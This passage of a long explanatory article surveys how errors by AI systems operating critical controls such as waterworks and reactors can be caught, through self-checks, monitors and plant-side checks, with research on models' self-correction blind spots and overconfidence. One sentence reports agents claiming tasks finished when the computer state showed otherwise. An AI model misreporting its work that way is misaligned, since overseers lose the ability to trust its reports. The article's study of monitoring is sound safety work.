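# Catching the errors of AI systems that operate critical controls

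## AI systems at critical controls and the errors they make

People and conventional programs have long issued the commands that run industrial plants, power grids, vehicles and waterworks, such as opening a valve or slowing a pump. AI systems are starting to issue some of these commands. An *AI operator* is an AI system that chooses commands and sends them to equipment. A *critical control* is a control that can cause death, major damage or the loss of an essential service if it is set wrongly. Examples include the chlorine pump of a waterworks and a control rod in a reactor.

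Several safeguards can keep a wrong command from causing harm. The AI operator may review its own command before sending it (a *self-check*). A program may compare the command with the state of the plant. A *monitor*, meaning a separate person, program or device that watches the AI operator or the plant, may raise an alarm or step in. Fixed limits outside the AI may block the command. Engineers developed most of these safeguards for human operators and conventional controllers, whose ways of failing they knew fairly well. It is much less clear how well the safeguards work when the operator is an AI that cannot reliably check its own actions. Such an AI could flood a street through error alone, without any bad intent. AI systems that deliberately evade oversight pose a different problem, which has its own literature.

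### The control loop and the protection system

A hypothetical waterworks has a storage tank, a pump that fills it, and a second pump that adds chlorine to the water main leading to the town. A sensor measures the depth of water in the tank as 3.1 metres. A controller compares this with the target of 4.0 metres and sends a command to run the filling pump faster. An actuator, a device that turns a signal into physical action, carries out the command. Here the actuator is the pump's motor. The water level rises, and the sensor takes a new reading. Engineers call this circuit a control loop, and it is closed because every command changes the readings on which the next command depends.

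That closure affects what it means for an AI operator to be right. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025), a paper on a model for reactor control, bases correctness on the physical consequences of the model's actions over time rather than the plausibility of an estimate. A dose of chlorine can look reasonable on a screen, but whether it is right depends on how fast the water is flowing and what the pump did with the previous command.

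Ordinary control runs continuously to keep the plant near its target. A protection system is separate, and on most days it does nothing. At the waterworks, it might be a float switch near the rim of the tank that cuts power to the filling pump when the water reaches it, whatever the controller has commanded. The switch has its own sensor and wiring because if it shared the controller's level sensor, it would miss the rising water whenever that sensor stuck. A protection system brings the plant to a *safe state*, a condition in which staff can leave it without harm, such as shutdown for a reactor. Runtime assurance applies the same idea to AI by having a trusted monitor override an untrusted controller before the plant crosses a limit.

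### Advice, supervision and direct control

How much a wrong output matters depends largely on how far it can go before a person or another program handles it. When an AI system gives *advice*, it recommends something and a person acts. In *supervisory control*, the AI system sets targets or limits for a conventional controller, which still moves the equipment. In *direct control*, its output goes to the actuator. Descriptions of AI "running" plants often fail to distinguish between these arrangements, or between routine service and plans or tests.

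The AI products used in the US nuclear fleet are mostly for paperwork, though reports of their spread can sound like AI in the control room. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum report that nearly all of the country's 94 reactors were offered AI this year and most accepted. One product is NIVA, a virtual assistant that helps staff search large collections of documents. Atomic Canyon launched it in August 2026, and industry bodies including the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations helped develop it, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). In Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, says it is meant to help workers do more and never to replace them. A second company, Nuclearn, claims more than 65 US partners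 for similar tools. Both companies' language models give their answers to people, and IEEE Spectrum, as quoted by Slashdot, stresses that neither is involved in operating a plant. A wrong answer from such a tool can still do harm, but only if an engineer believes it.

Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes research at Argonne National Laboratory, where engineers have combined their diagnostic tool PRO-AID with generative AI to give operators a clear explanation of what has gone wrong in the plant. Off the coast of Norway, the oil company Aker BP is building Yggdrasil, a field with three platforms that staff will run from a control room in Stavanger. Two of the platforms will normally have no crew. Gerhard Koch, a vice president of the supplier Siemens Energy, writes in the trade magazine POWER that production should start in 2027 and that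 the eventual ambition is a start-up at the press of one button. The companies have reason to be cautious because, he writes, a start-up brings pumps and compressors back in a precise sequence, and a single misstep can mean a week of lost production. For now, the two companies are developing recommendations, in the form of alerts, ranked lists of actions and shift plans, while people keep the final authority. Koch's account of these limits is probably reliable, since a supplier has an incentive to make its product sound further along than it is.

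For supervisory control there is at least a theory. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey ways of putting a language model into a control system and find one arrangement across recent research: the model acts as a slow supervisor above a fast, certified controller. Every few seconds or minutes the model returns a set of parameters θ, for instance a target level. The controller below, which works in milliseconds, holds on to the latest θ until the next one arrives. Du and Chan write the model's output as

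θ = θ\* + δ,

where θ\* is the ideal setting and δ is the model's error. If the controller's output never changes by more than L times the change in θ, then the disturbance that reaches the equipment is at most L times the size of δ. Small errors above stay small below, and engineers can analyse them with the tools they already use for noise and delay. The other weaknesses of language models translate too. A slow answer acts like a delayed sensor. A failed call acts like a lost packet, after which the controller simply keeps its last setting. Invented content is the awkward one, because it corrupts information where a lost packet merely withholds it.

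All of this depends on δ being small. The survey assumes only that large errors are unlikely, and it allows for distributions in which they are not very unlikely. A target of 40 metres instead of 4.0 is a large disturbance, and so is a correct target sent to the wrong tank. Du and Chan offer their stability argument as a template for design, not as a theorem, and they call the lack of formal proofs the field's central open problem. They also want every output of the model to pass through a safety filter before anything moves. A fast controller underneath the model protects against jerky or late instructions, but it will still steer the plant to a wrong target.

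Some AI systems already act without a person approving each change. The research organisation RAND describes grid operators who use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. It also describes two recent applications, one that adjusts the heating and cooling of commercial and industrial buildings and one that shifts electricity use to cheaper hours. In a model of one bitterly cold week in Europe, the heating and cooling system more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10 per cent. A single building's thermostat is hardly a critical control, but large numbers of such systems on one grid may be. RAND also ran thousands of simulations of a power grid and found that its performance began to decline as more of the grid's operators acquired AI, because the operators without it struggled to respond to moves they did not expect.

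The clearest case of direct control at a reactor is a test at PUR-1, a low-power reactor that Purdue University uses mainly for teaching and as a source of radiation for research. PUR-1 is the first US reactor that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed to operate with fully digital instrumentation and control, according to *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026). The digital equipment dates from 2019 and makes the reactor convenient for testing AI and autonomous control, as Purdue University's *At Indiana’s only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* explains. In July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory (2026) announced that its researchers and colleagues at Purdue and the University of Illinois had adjusted the reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time. They first used an automatic digital control loop, then made it more autonomous with a reinforcement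 learning model, a program that learns by trial and reward. The instructions moved an auxiliary control rod to smooth out small fluctuations in power, and nobody at the site had to handle a rod, as American Nuclear Society's *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* reports.

Throughout the test, the reactor's own safety systems kept full control. Control and protection were separate in practice, since the learned model could move a rod slightly but a separate system could overrule it at any moment. The test shows that this arrangement works on a real reactor. It gives much less indication of how often such a model would send a wrong command over years of service, because small corrections at low power test few of the ways it could fail. Chatzidakis (2026), the associate director of PUR-1, set the project's goal as validating *semi*-autonomous control experimentally,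 and that term seems accurate. This line of research has long had the same weakness. Engineers have tried learned controllers on reactors since at least the 1990s, and *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* argues that they still mostly judge these controllers by how closely a single run follows its target, when what matters is reliability across many independent scenarios.

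Plans go much further. In January 2026, John Wagner, the director of Idaho National Laboratory, told the US House of Representatives about PROMETHEUS, a demonstration reactor to be "designed, analyzed, manufactured, and operated by AI systems with minimal human intervention". The laboratory announced a partnership on it with the chip maker NVIDIA in February. POWER describes the work so far as largely computational: training models on supercomputers, speeding up simulation codes, and checking digital replicas against data from existing reactors. The Department of Energy's own roadmap, described in the same article, includes workflows with a human in the loop, which is hard to reconcile with minimal human intervention. In December 2025, a scientist from the Department presented a future of nuclear power shaped by AI at a symposium of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and 404 Media's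 *Atoms for Algorithms* reported the talk as a vision of AI replacing people in power plants. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies issued guidance on AI in industrial control that same month. PROMETHEUS is still a plan, and it is better compared with the test at PUR-1 than with the document assistants used at operating plants.

### Slips and mistakes

Psychologists who study human error distinguish slips from mistakes. In a *slip*, a person intends the right action but carries it out wrongly, for example by opening the right valve to the wrong setting. In a *mistake*, the person does what they intended, but the intention was wrong because they misjudged the situation. The distinction also applies to an AI operator, without any theory of machine minds, if "intention" means only the plan the system has produced, such as "bring the tank to 4.0 metres". Suppose an AI operator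 now runs the invented waterworks. The table lists some ways it could go wrong.

| Error | What happens at the waterworks | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | The plan is 2 litres of chlorine solution an hour. The command carries the number 2 to a pump that counts in litres a minute. | Slip |
| Wrong target | The plan is to slow the filling pump. The command goes to the chlorine pump. | Slip |
| Skipped step | The plan is to open a valve and then start the pump behind it. The pump starts against a closed valve. | Slip |
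| Stale reading | The AI operator goes on filling because its latest level reading is 40 minutes old. The tank is already full. | Mistake |
| Invented plant state | The AI operator's summary has the standby pump running, which no sensor has reported, so it stops the main pump. | Mistake |
| Wrong diagnosis | A dirty sensor shows too little chlorine. The AI operator infers a weak dose and raises it. | Mistake |

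Some errors are harder to classify. A wrong unit is a slip if the plan was right and the error arose in entering the command. But if the AI operator's internal picture of the plant has the wrong unit for that pump, every later dose will be a mistake, even when the command matches the plan. Stale readings are partly due to the technology, because a language model needs time to compute and its answer always describes the plant as it was when the computation began. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters for a large tank but may matter a great deal for a reactor.

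After a slip, the AI operator's command doesn't match its plan, so comparing them can reveal the error without checking the plant. After a mistake, the reasoning is consistent and the command follows from it, so only evidence from outside the operator's own account, such as a second chlorine sensor, can reveal the error.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who build dependable systems give the words *failure*, *fault* and *error* distinct technical meanings, which are easily confused with their everyday ones. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) define them in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. A *failure* occurs when a system departs from its specified or expected behaviour. The cause is a *fault*, which may lie in the design or in a broken part. Between the two comes the *error*, an incorrect value or configuration in the system's internal state. With the dirty chlorine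 sensor, the dirt is the fault, the false reading in the controller's memory is the error, and over-chlorinated water at the tap is the failure.

A component's failure is a fault in the larger system. A wrong command is a failure of the AI operator, because that component has departed from its expected behaviour, but it is only a fault in the waterworks as a whole, and there is still time to respond. Outside such analyses, people call any wrong command an error, which is harmless unless someone needs to say exactly where in the chain a check sits.

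Bloomfield and Rushby use the chain to sort safety strategies. *Fault avoidance* keeps errors from arising, through rigorous design and near-complete understanding of how the system works. *Fault tolerance* detects an error and corrects it before it becomes a failure. If that does not work, the last option is to make the failure safe, as when a train stops on the line instead of crashing. Conventional critical systems rely mainly on avoidance. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that AI systems cannot do so at present, because their behaviour comes from training and nobody understands their inner workings well enough to vouch for them. They would therefore put little trust in the AI component and surround it with simpler guards. Another school tries to make the AI itself trustworthy through training, testing and internal guardrails. Bloomfield and Rushby grant that both approaches have merit and that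 real systems will fall somewhere between them.

Their argument is persuasive, but a guard can recognise an error only if someone has specified precisely what counts as one. It is easy to specify that a tank must not overflow, but much harder to specify the right amount of chlorine for today's water. Guards on single components also do nothing about what Bloomfield and Rushby call system failures, in which every part works as its designers required but the combination goes wrong. They count Three Mile Island among these, and RAND's simulated grid looks like a mild example.

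### What a check lets through

Now give the invented waterworks some numbers. Its AI operator sends 1,000 commands a day and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, which makes one wrong command a day. Between the AI operator and the pumps stands a check. The *coverage* of the check is the share of wrong commands that it catches, and a wrong command that it lets through is a *miss*. With N commands a day, a share p of them wrong, and coverage c, the average number of misses a day is

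N × p × (1 − c) = 1,000 × 0.001 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.1

for a check with 90 per cent coverage. That leaves one uncaught error every ten days, or about 36 a year. It is an average, and a lucky stretch proves little. If the errors fall at random, 37 per cent of all ten-day periods will pass without a miss, and so will one month in twenty, which is long enough for the staff to conclude that the problem has gone away.

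For systems that need assurance, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a bound of, say, one harmful failure in a million demands. The waterworks has one miss in ten days, or one in 10,000 commands. Not every miss does harm, since a slightly wrong pump speed may pass unnoticed, but if every one did, the rate of harmful failures would be a hundred times that bound. The check would then need a coverage of 99.9 per cent to meet the bound with the same AI operator.

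A check's coverage also depends on the mix of errors, which the coverage figure doesn't show. Suppose nine in ten of the AI operator's wrong commands are slips and the rest are mistakes. A check that compares each command with the plan catches every slip but no mistakes, so its coverage is 90 per cent. If a sensor then begins to drift and mistakes become as common as slips, coverage falls to 50 per cent, even though the check hasn't changed.

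A check can also raise a *false alarm*, which is an alarm or intervention when nothing was wrong. The AI operator sends 999 correct commands a day, so a check that wrongly stops 1 in 100 of them produces about ten false alarms a day, compared with 0.9 real ones. Only about one alarm in twelve is real. Stricter settings usually raise both coverage and the number of false alarms.

Errors also have to be caught soon enough. The *time to harm* is the time from a wrong command until nobody can prevent the damage. Suppose that the float switch at the tank has stuck, the tank has room for another 500 cubic metres, and the filling pump delivers 250 cubic metres an hour more than the town draws. The water will reach the rim in two hours. Water overdosed with chlorine reaches the first house in 40 minutes. A worker who walks round the plant once an hour, and immediately spots and stops any fault, will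 always get to the tank in time, but will catch an overdose in time only if the visit falls within the first 40 minutes, which happens two times in three.

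## How an AI system checks its own actions

A self-check is the earliest and cheapest safeguard at the waterworks. It needs no second sensor and no worker on a round, and it happens before the AI operator sends the command, long before overdosed water could reach the first house. Its weakness is that the AI is reviewing its own work. How much this matters depends on the form of the check, and even more on whether the wrong command was a slip or a mistake.

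### Forms of self-check

Two errors from the invented waterworks can serve as test cases. In the slip, the AI operator uses the wrong unit and delivers sixty times too much chlorine. In the mistake, it doubles a correct dose because of a dirty sensor.

The simplest self-check is to re-read the command before sending it. A language model works from a *context*, the text available to it, which here contains the readings, the plan and the proposed command. If the context also includes the pump's manual, re-reading can expose the slip, because the plan gives a rate per hour and the manual gives a rate per minute. It is much less likely to expose the doubled dose, because the low reading, the plan to raise the dose and the command that raises it are all consistent.

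A checklist replaces the general question with specific ones, such as which pump this is, what unit it counts in, and how old the latest reading is. These questions are more useful when the AI operator can answer them from data rather than from its own assumptions. It can take the age of a reading from the time stamp, so a checklist can catch slips and also some mistakes, such as acting on a stale tank level. But if a checklist includes whether the chlorine sensor is clean, and the data contains no evidence either way, the AI operator can only repeat its assumption. A checklist also covers only the errors its author foresaw.

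In a fresh-context review, engineers start a new instance of the same model and give it the command and the plant data, but not the reasoning that led to the command. If that reasoning was wrong, it can't sway the reviewer. However, the reviewer has the same training and receives the same data, including any wrong reading from a dirty sensor, so it may still make the same mistake.

Another method is to have the model solve the problem several times and compare the answers. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so repeated runs differ. Suppose the AI operator gets the pump's unit wrong in one attempt out of ten, and each attempt is independent of the others. With three attempts and a majority vote, the wrong unit wins with probability

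3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

which is less than a third of the original rate. The vote does nothing about the dirty sensor. All three attempts start from the same false reading, and all three will probably raise the dose.

Finally, the model can rate its confidence in a command and, when the rating is low, request help instead of sending the command. This works only if the model's confidence is lower for wrong commands than for right ones.

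### How people notice their own errors

People have the same difficulty with their own mistakes, and psychologists have studied it for decades. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) reviews this work, starting from psychologist James Reason's 1990 account of human error. Reason gives three ways an error can come to light. People can notice it themselves while acting, the environment can reveal it, or somebody else can point it out.

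The first way is to compare an action with the intention behind it. A typist often knows that a finger has hit the wrong key before looking at the screen. Someone who meant to make coffee notices the mismatch a little later, on finding a teabag in the cup. A mistake produces no such mismatch. The psychologist Abigail Sellen therefore held that internal feedback reveals only slips, and that people discover mistakes through something external, either an unexpected result or a physical obstacle. She based her classification on *Detection of Everyday Errors*, a diary study of nearly 600 slips and mistakes.

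*Perspectives on Human Error* describes research on pilots who fairly often misread instruments or operated the wrong control, especially when they were busy, but who often caught these errors before any harm followed. According to a review by Blavier and colleagues, David Woods (1984) found that operators in simulated nuclear emergencies easily detected their own errors of execution, but it took an outsider with a "new mind" to identify errors of diagnosis. The review gives no figures, so it can't be used to estimate how often either kind of error is caught. Blavier and colleagues suggest, drawing on later work by Nyssen, that operators miss errors of diagnosis because they become fixated on their picture of the system and stop revising it.

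The comparison between a typist and an AI operator is not exact. A typist can go by sensations in the fingers, whereas a language model has only text, and if the plan drops out of a long context, the model has nothing to compare the command with. But the same basic logic applies to both. If an AI operator wrongly believes that the water has too little chlorine, that belief leads it to increase the dose and then makes the larger dose look right when it reviews the command.

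Engineers can start an AI operator afresh at any time, which they couldn't do with Woods's operators. Only testing can show whether the restarted system judges the situation as a different person would, or as the same system without its earlier notes. The tests so far come from mathematics, medical images and software, so they are indirect evidence about plant control, and the rates they report shouldn't be read as rates for pumps and valves.

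### Errors shown as the model's own

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether a language model's response to an error depends on who appears to have made it. He put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. In the example he prints, the question is what 1 + 1 is and the wrong answer is 3. The model corrects the user at some length, but when the 3 is in its own reply, it stops without correcting it.

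The design separates two explanations that are otherwise hard to tell apart. A model may fail to correct an error because it doesn't know better, or because it does know better and nothing prompts it to use that knowledge. If it corrects the user's error and leaves the identical one in its own reply, it evidently knew better. Tsui calls the gap a blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in its own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message).

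Tsui defines a model's blind spot as the percentage by which its correction rate falls when errors are in its own replies rather than in user messages. A model that corrects 60 per cent of errors in user messages and 15 per cent of those in its own replies has a blind spot of 75 per cent. Tsui tested models on 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with an error inserted into the working, and 448 harder problems with real errors made by other models. The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 open models. It was somewhat smaller in two commercial models, at 52.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

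All 14 models answer directly. *Reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, had a small blind spot or none, and some corrected errors in their own replies slightly more often than errors in the user's messages. Most of the strongest current models are reasoning models, so an AI operator would probably use one, and developers have already largely removed the 64.5 per cent blind spot from models of this kind.

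The inserted errors are also a special case, because most of them resemble slips, where the model could easily have got the answer right. Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When he presented these errors as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. He reasonably reads this as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. But it also means that the models missed at least 89 per cent of the natural errors even when these weren't presented as their own. Some models may have lacked the knowledge, and others may have had it and failed again to use it. Either way, showing the AI operator its own command as someone else's would probably help much more with the wrong unit than with the dirty sensor.

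*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models catch their own mistakes. It gave six small open models questions about medical images, such as which side of the body a finding is on, and then asked each model in a fresh context whether its answer was correct. The models accepted 71.0 per cent of their wrong answers. About half of all their verdicts were wrong, and most of these errors were approvals of wrong answers.

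A lenient reviewer would approve anybody's errors, so this result alone doesn't show that authorship matters. Jin and colleagues therefore had every model judge the wrong answers of all six with the source hidden, then adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing its errors were. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high as for other models' errors. For a model that accepts half of the other models' wrong answers, that range would mean accepting 70 to 90 per cent of its own.

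Whatever in a model's training makes it misread an image probably also makes the misreading look right when the model checks it. Bias toward their own work is an unlikely explanation, since the models were not shown the source. The error resembles the nuclear operators' fixation, and checking in a fresh context does not correct it.

The finding may not extend to all models. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), commercial models judged software repairs. GPT-5.2-Codex was 23 points more confident in its own repairs than in those of other developers' models, while Gemini 3 Pro was 19 points more confident in GPT's repairs than in its own. Both models were more confident in GPT's repairs, which did succeed more often, so the gaps may at least partly reflect quality. Jin and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by looking only at wrong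 answers. However, their models were small, and five of them did 22 to 34 points worse on medical images than on ordinary ones. The strongest current models could plausibly show an own-error effect, but this has not been proven.

### Answering again and comparing

A model may repeat an error when it judges a wrong answer, and it often does so even when the answer is hidden and it solves the problem again. When Jin and colleagues tried this second method with answers they knew to be wrong, 79.0 per cent of the new answers were the same as the old error or compatible with it. They did not test a vote among many samples, but a vote can't help much when nearly four in five new attempts agree with the error.

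They also replaced each image with a similar one from another case and asked the model about the same answer again. The model still approved about two-thirds of the answers it had wrongly approved before, and 70 per cent of those it had correctly approved. Looking at the images again had evidently contributed little to either kind of approval.

Agreement between a model's answers can be a bad sign. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured how often a model agrees with itself when it produces something and then judges it. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers its own question. Self-agreement differed widely among ten commercial and open models tested on 491 concepts, and scores on ordinary benchmarks did not explain the differences. The models that agreed with themselves more also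 reproduced more errors from a set of medical errors that physicians had confirmed.

This correlation across ten models in one field does not establish that consistency causes error. It still warns anyone buying an AI operator that a system that applies a wrong idea the same way every time will easily pass its own reviews. Disagreement between runs can reveal slips, because they vary from run to run, but agreement does not rule out a mistake, since the system would be expected to repeat it.

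### Confidence and abstention

The most useful study on confidence is by Kaddour and colleagues, because it used systems that carry out long tasks. Three models, GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, wrote fixes for 100 real software problems. A second copy of the same model then examined each fix, without being able to run it, and estimated the probability that it worked. All three models now have successors.

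| Model | Average stated confidence | Repairs that worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Overconfidence of this size is easy to correct if it is the only problem with a model's estimates. If a model always estimates its chance of success at 73 per cent but succeeds 35 per cent of the time, an engineer can scale its estimates down. Kaddour and colleagues found that a standard statistical adjustment removed almost all of the average error in GPT's estimates.

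More seriously, the estimates barely distinguish good repairs from bad ones. Given a random pair of repairs, one that worked and one that failed, GPT gave the working repair the higher estimate 58 per cent of the time, Claude 55 per cent and Gemini 51 per cent. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent, and a useful reviewer would nearly always rate the working repair higher. Scaling the estimates down doesn't change their order. It would make GPT's estimates accurate on average, but most would be near 35 per cent for good and bad repairs alike. An AI operator with confidence estimates like these could abstain from more wrong commands only by also abstaining from nearly as large a share of the right ones.

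The models did slightly better before any repair existed, when they had only the problem description and the program. The figures were 62 per cent for GPT, 64 for Claude and 53 for Gemini. With 100 tasks the differences are not statistically significant, but all three models did better without a repair to look at, and Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. In one case the model gave a task a 45 per cent chance of success because the exact name of a browser setting was hard to know without a reference. It raised its estimate to 82 per cent after seeing a finished repair that had in fact failed. Estimates made during the work were no better, since confidence fell over the course of most tasks, and by about the same amount whether the task was heading for success or failure.

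Even a good signal of doubt is useful only if it affects what the system does. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models have limited but detectable knowledge of their own reliability, and that they often don't use it to regulate their actions. A model can express doubt about a command and send it anyway. If a waterworks wants low confidence to stop a command, putting that rule in an ordinary program between the AI operator and the pump would be safer than relying on the model to follow it.

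### Agents that test their own work

Besides reviewing its answers, an *agent*, a system that acts through tools over many steps, can check whether its actions had the intended effect. It doesn't always do so. The same survey cites a study by Shapira and colleagues (2026) in which agents reported tasks as finished when the state of the computer showed that they were not.

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how well such checks work. They had ten models attempt each of 89 command-line tasks three times. For every run, they found when the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt the computer's state at that moment, and applied the official test to it. They then compared the result with what the agent's own first round of checks had revealed. Other language models labelled the runs, and a human review of 20 runs found the labels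 fully correct for roughly four in five, so the paper's percentages are approximate.

The agents checked their solutions in 99.53 per cent of cases without being told to. In those first checks, they found 61.43 per cent of the wrong solutions. They then repaired 49.36 per cent of the errors found.

Average coverage, as this report defines it, was about 61 per cent. Two recent commercial models did worse, GPT-5.5 with 49.60 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 with 57.79, while a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reached 69.75. The most likely explanation is that the models make different kinds of errors. The small model's first solution was wrong 88 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for the stronger models. Presumably many of the small model's errors were obvious, while the stronger models made mostly subtle ones. If so, a better AI operator will make fewer errors, but its self-check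 may catch a smaller share of them. The stronger models were also much better at repair, with success rates above 70 per cent.

Self-checking helped these agents. The share of tasks solved rose on average from 32 per cent at the first complete solution to 57 per cent at the last. But the checks had two advantages that a plant might not offer. First, they were partly external checks, because they used evidence from outside the model, such as a compiler rejecting a faulty program. At a plant, that evidence would come from sensors and simulations. Second, an agent at a command line can often try again after a failure, whereas chlorine that has entered a water main cannot be taken back out.

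False alarms would also be a bigger problem at a plant, where nearly all commands are correct, than in this study, where about two-thirds of the first solutions were wrong. When a check in the study reported an error, it was right 92.65 per cent of the time, but even an alarm raised at random would have been right about two-thirds of the time. The agents' checks did not pass just under 10 per cent of correct solutions. If the same rates applied at the waterworks, the self-check would hold up as many as 97 correct commands a day and catch the day's one wrong command on about three days in five. A pump command is much simpler than a programming task, so the true rates may be far better, but they would have to be many times better for the check to be practical.

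### Training and prompting a better self-check

A good reply to much of this evidence is that self-checking is a skill developers have only begun to train. Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" after an inserted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent. It raised the share of correct answers from the open model DeepSeek-V3 from 57 to 90 per cent, almost level with the reasoning model built on it. He also trained a small model further on 5,306 worked examples, many of which contained errors and their corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0 per cent. He attributes the blind spot to common training sets for chat models, which contain almost no examples of self-correction because people prefer to write and reward polished answers. When he altered the internal signal that distinguishes the model's own text from the user's, two small models began to correct their own replies more often,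 which supports his view that they already had the ability.

These gains are large, but they were measured only on items that contained an error. The results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer, which matters at the waterworks because nearly every command there is correct.

Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewer to search for bugs before estimating the chance that a repair was correct, instead of only asking whether it was correct. The share of failed repairs rated at 70 per cent or higher fell from 72 to 45 per cent. One repair added a field to a list of data that a library website fetches. The ordinary reviewer found this sensible and gave it an 85 per cent chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25 per cent, because it followed the data further and correctly saw that another part of the program would drop the field before it reached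 the reader.

For GPT, though, the new instructions lowered confidence in good repairs by 11 points and in bad repairs by 12, so the reviewer became no better at telling good repairs from bad ones. For Gemini and Claude, the drop was clearly larger for bad repairs, which is the desired result, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. The more thorough search also cost about twice as much.

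Luo and colleagues made the most direct attempt at training agents to check their own work. They let a weaker model, the student, work on a task until it had a complete solution. A stronger model, the teacher, then tested and repaired that solution. The student trained on the teacher's part of the work, so it saw how to deal with the kinds of errors it makes. The share of tasks solved rose by 9.74 to 16.85 percentage points across three student models, and the best of them went from 46 to 63 per cent.

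A little over half of this improvement came from testing and repair. On average, the students' first solutions improved by 5.5 points, and the gains they made afterwards grew by 7.2. The teacher's own checks exposed only 54 per cent of its wrong solutions. A student can learn good habits from such a teacher, but training alone is unlikely to bring coverage anywhere near the 99.9 per cent that the waterworks needs. Training students to copy the teacher's entire work also carries a risk, as one student trained this way lost 26 points on a different set of software problems. Training that started from the student's own solutions avoided most of this loss, which matters for plants because few of them will closely resemble the training data.

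MirageCheck, a method from Jin and colleagues, is the remedy that deals most directly with mistakes. After a model approves its own answer, it solves the problem again without seeing that answer. If this produces a different answer, the model reduces the disagreement to one small question about the image. A fresh copy of the model answers the question without seeing either earlier answer, and the method then determines which one the observation supports. The approval stands only if the observation supports the original answer. MirageCheck lowered the share of wrong answers accepted by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only judged the problem afresh. In an earlier trial of the same idea, asking the small question caught 23.9 per cent of the wrongful approvals but also overturned 12.1 per cent of the correct ones.

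If the AI operator at the waterworks believes the dose is weak, the rival explanation would be that the sensor is dirty. A separate test of the water would settle the matter, but this requires a second measurement, and the AI operator has to consider the rival explanation to begin with. The method therefore seems a real but limited improvement on asking a model whether it is sure. Prompting and training help most when the model already had what it needed to recognize the error. Correcting a wrong belief about the plant will more often require something the model does not yet have.

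### The self-check at the waterworks

Suppose that half of the AI operator's wrong commands are slips and half are mistakes, and that its self-check catches 80 per cent of the slips and 20 per cent of the mistakes. These rates are invented, though the order between them follows the research on people. The overall coverage is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

With one wrong command a day, the self-check misses one every two days, or about 180 a year. That is one miss in 2,000 commands. If every miss did harm, the rate of harm would be 500 times Bloomfield and Rushby's bound of one in a million.

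Even if the self-check caught every slip, its coverage would rise only to 60 per cent. Running it twice would raise coverage to 66 per cent (96 per cent of slips and 36 per cent of mistakes) if the second pass caught the same shares of whatever the first had missed. That assumes the second pass is independent of the first, and for mistakes it mostly isn't. When Jin and colleagues let models answer, check and revise over five rounds, between 67 and 96 per cent of the initially wrong answers, depending on the set of images, were still wrong at the end and approved by the checker. At most 6 per cent had been corrected.

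The self-check also changes the mix of errors. Out of ten wrong commands, five are slips and five are mistakes. The self-check catches four of the slips and one of the mistakes, so one slip and four mistakes get through. A later check that mainly catches slips will therefore catch a much smaller share of the errors that reach it at the waterworks than it did in a trial on the AI operator's unfiltered commands.

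## Checking commands against the plant, before and after they act

Most errors that a self-check misses are mistakes, and detecting them requires evidence from outside the AI operator. That evidence may come from the pump's manual, a calculation of where the chlorine will go, or a second sensor further down the main. An ordinary program can compare this evidence with the command, and the AI operator's confidence doesn't affect the result.

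### One dose of chlorine, from plan to tap

Suppose the chlorine solution at the invented waterworks contains 120 grams of chlorine per litre, and the main carries 300 cubic metres of water an hour. If the pump adds q litres of solution an hour, each litre of water receives

120 × q / 300 = 0.4q

milligrams of chlorine. The usual dose of 2 litres an hour gives 0.8 milligrams per litre. With the wrong unit, the pump adds 2 litres a minute, or 120 an hour, which gives 48. The dirty sensor shows 0.4 when the true value is 0.8, so the AI operator doubles the dose to 4 litres an hour, which gives 1.6. That is not dangerous in itself, but if dirt keeps building up on the sensor, the dose will keep rising.

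A program first checks that the command names an existing device, a quantity and a unit. The AI operator can write "2 litres an hour" and the program converts this for the pump, which makes unit errors less likely. *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026), which has a language model propose interventions at a water treatment plant, goes further and lets the model specify only a few physical quantities, such as how much to drain from a tank and for how long.

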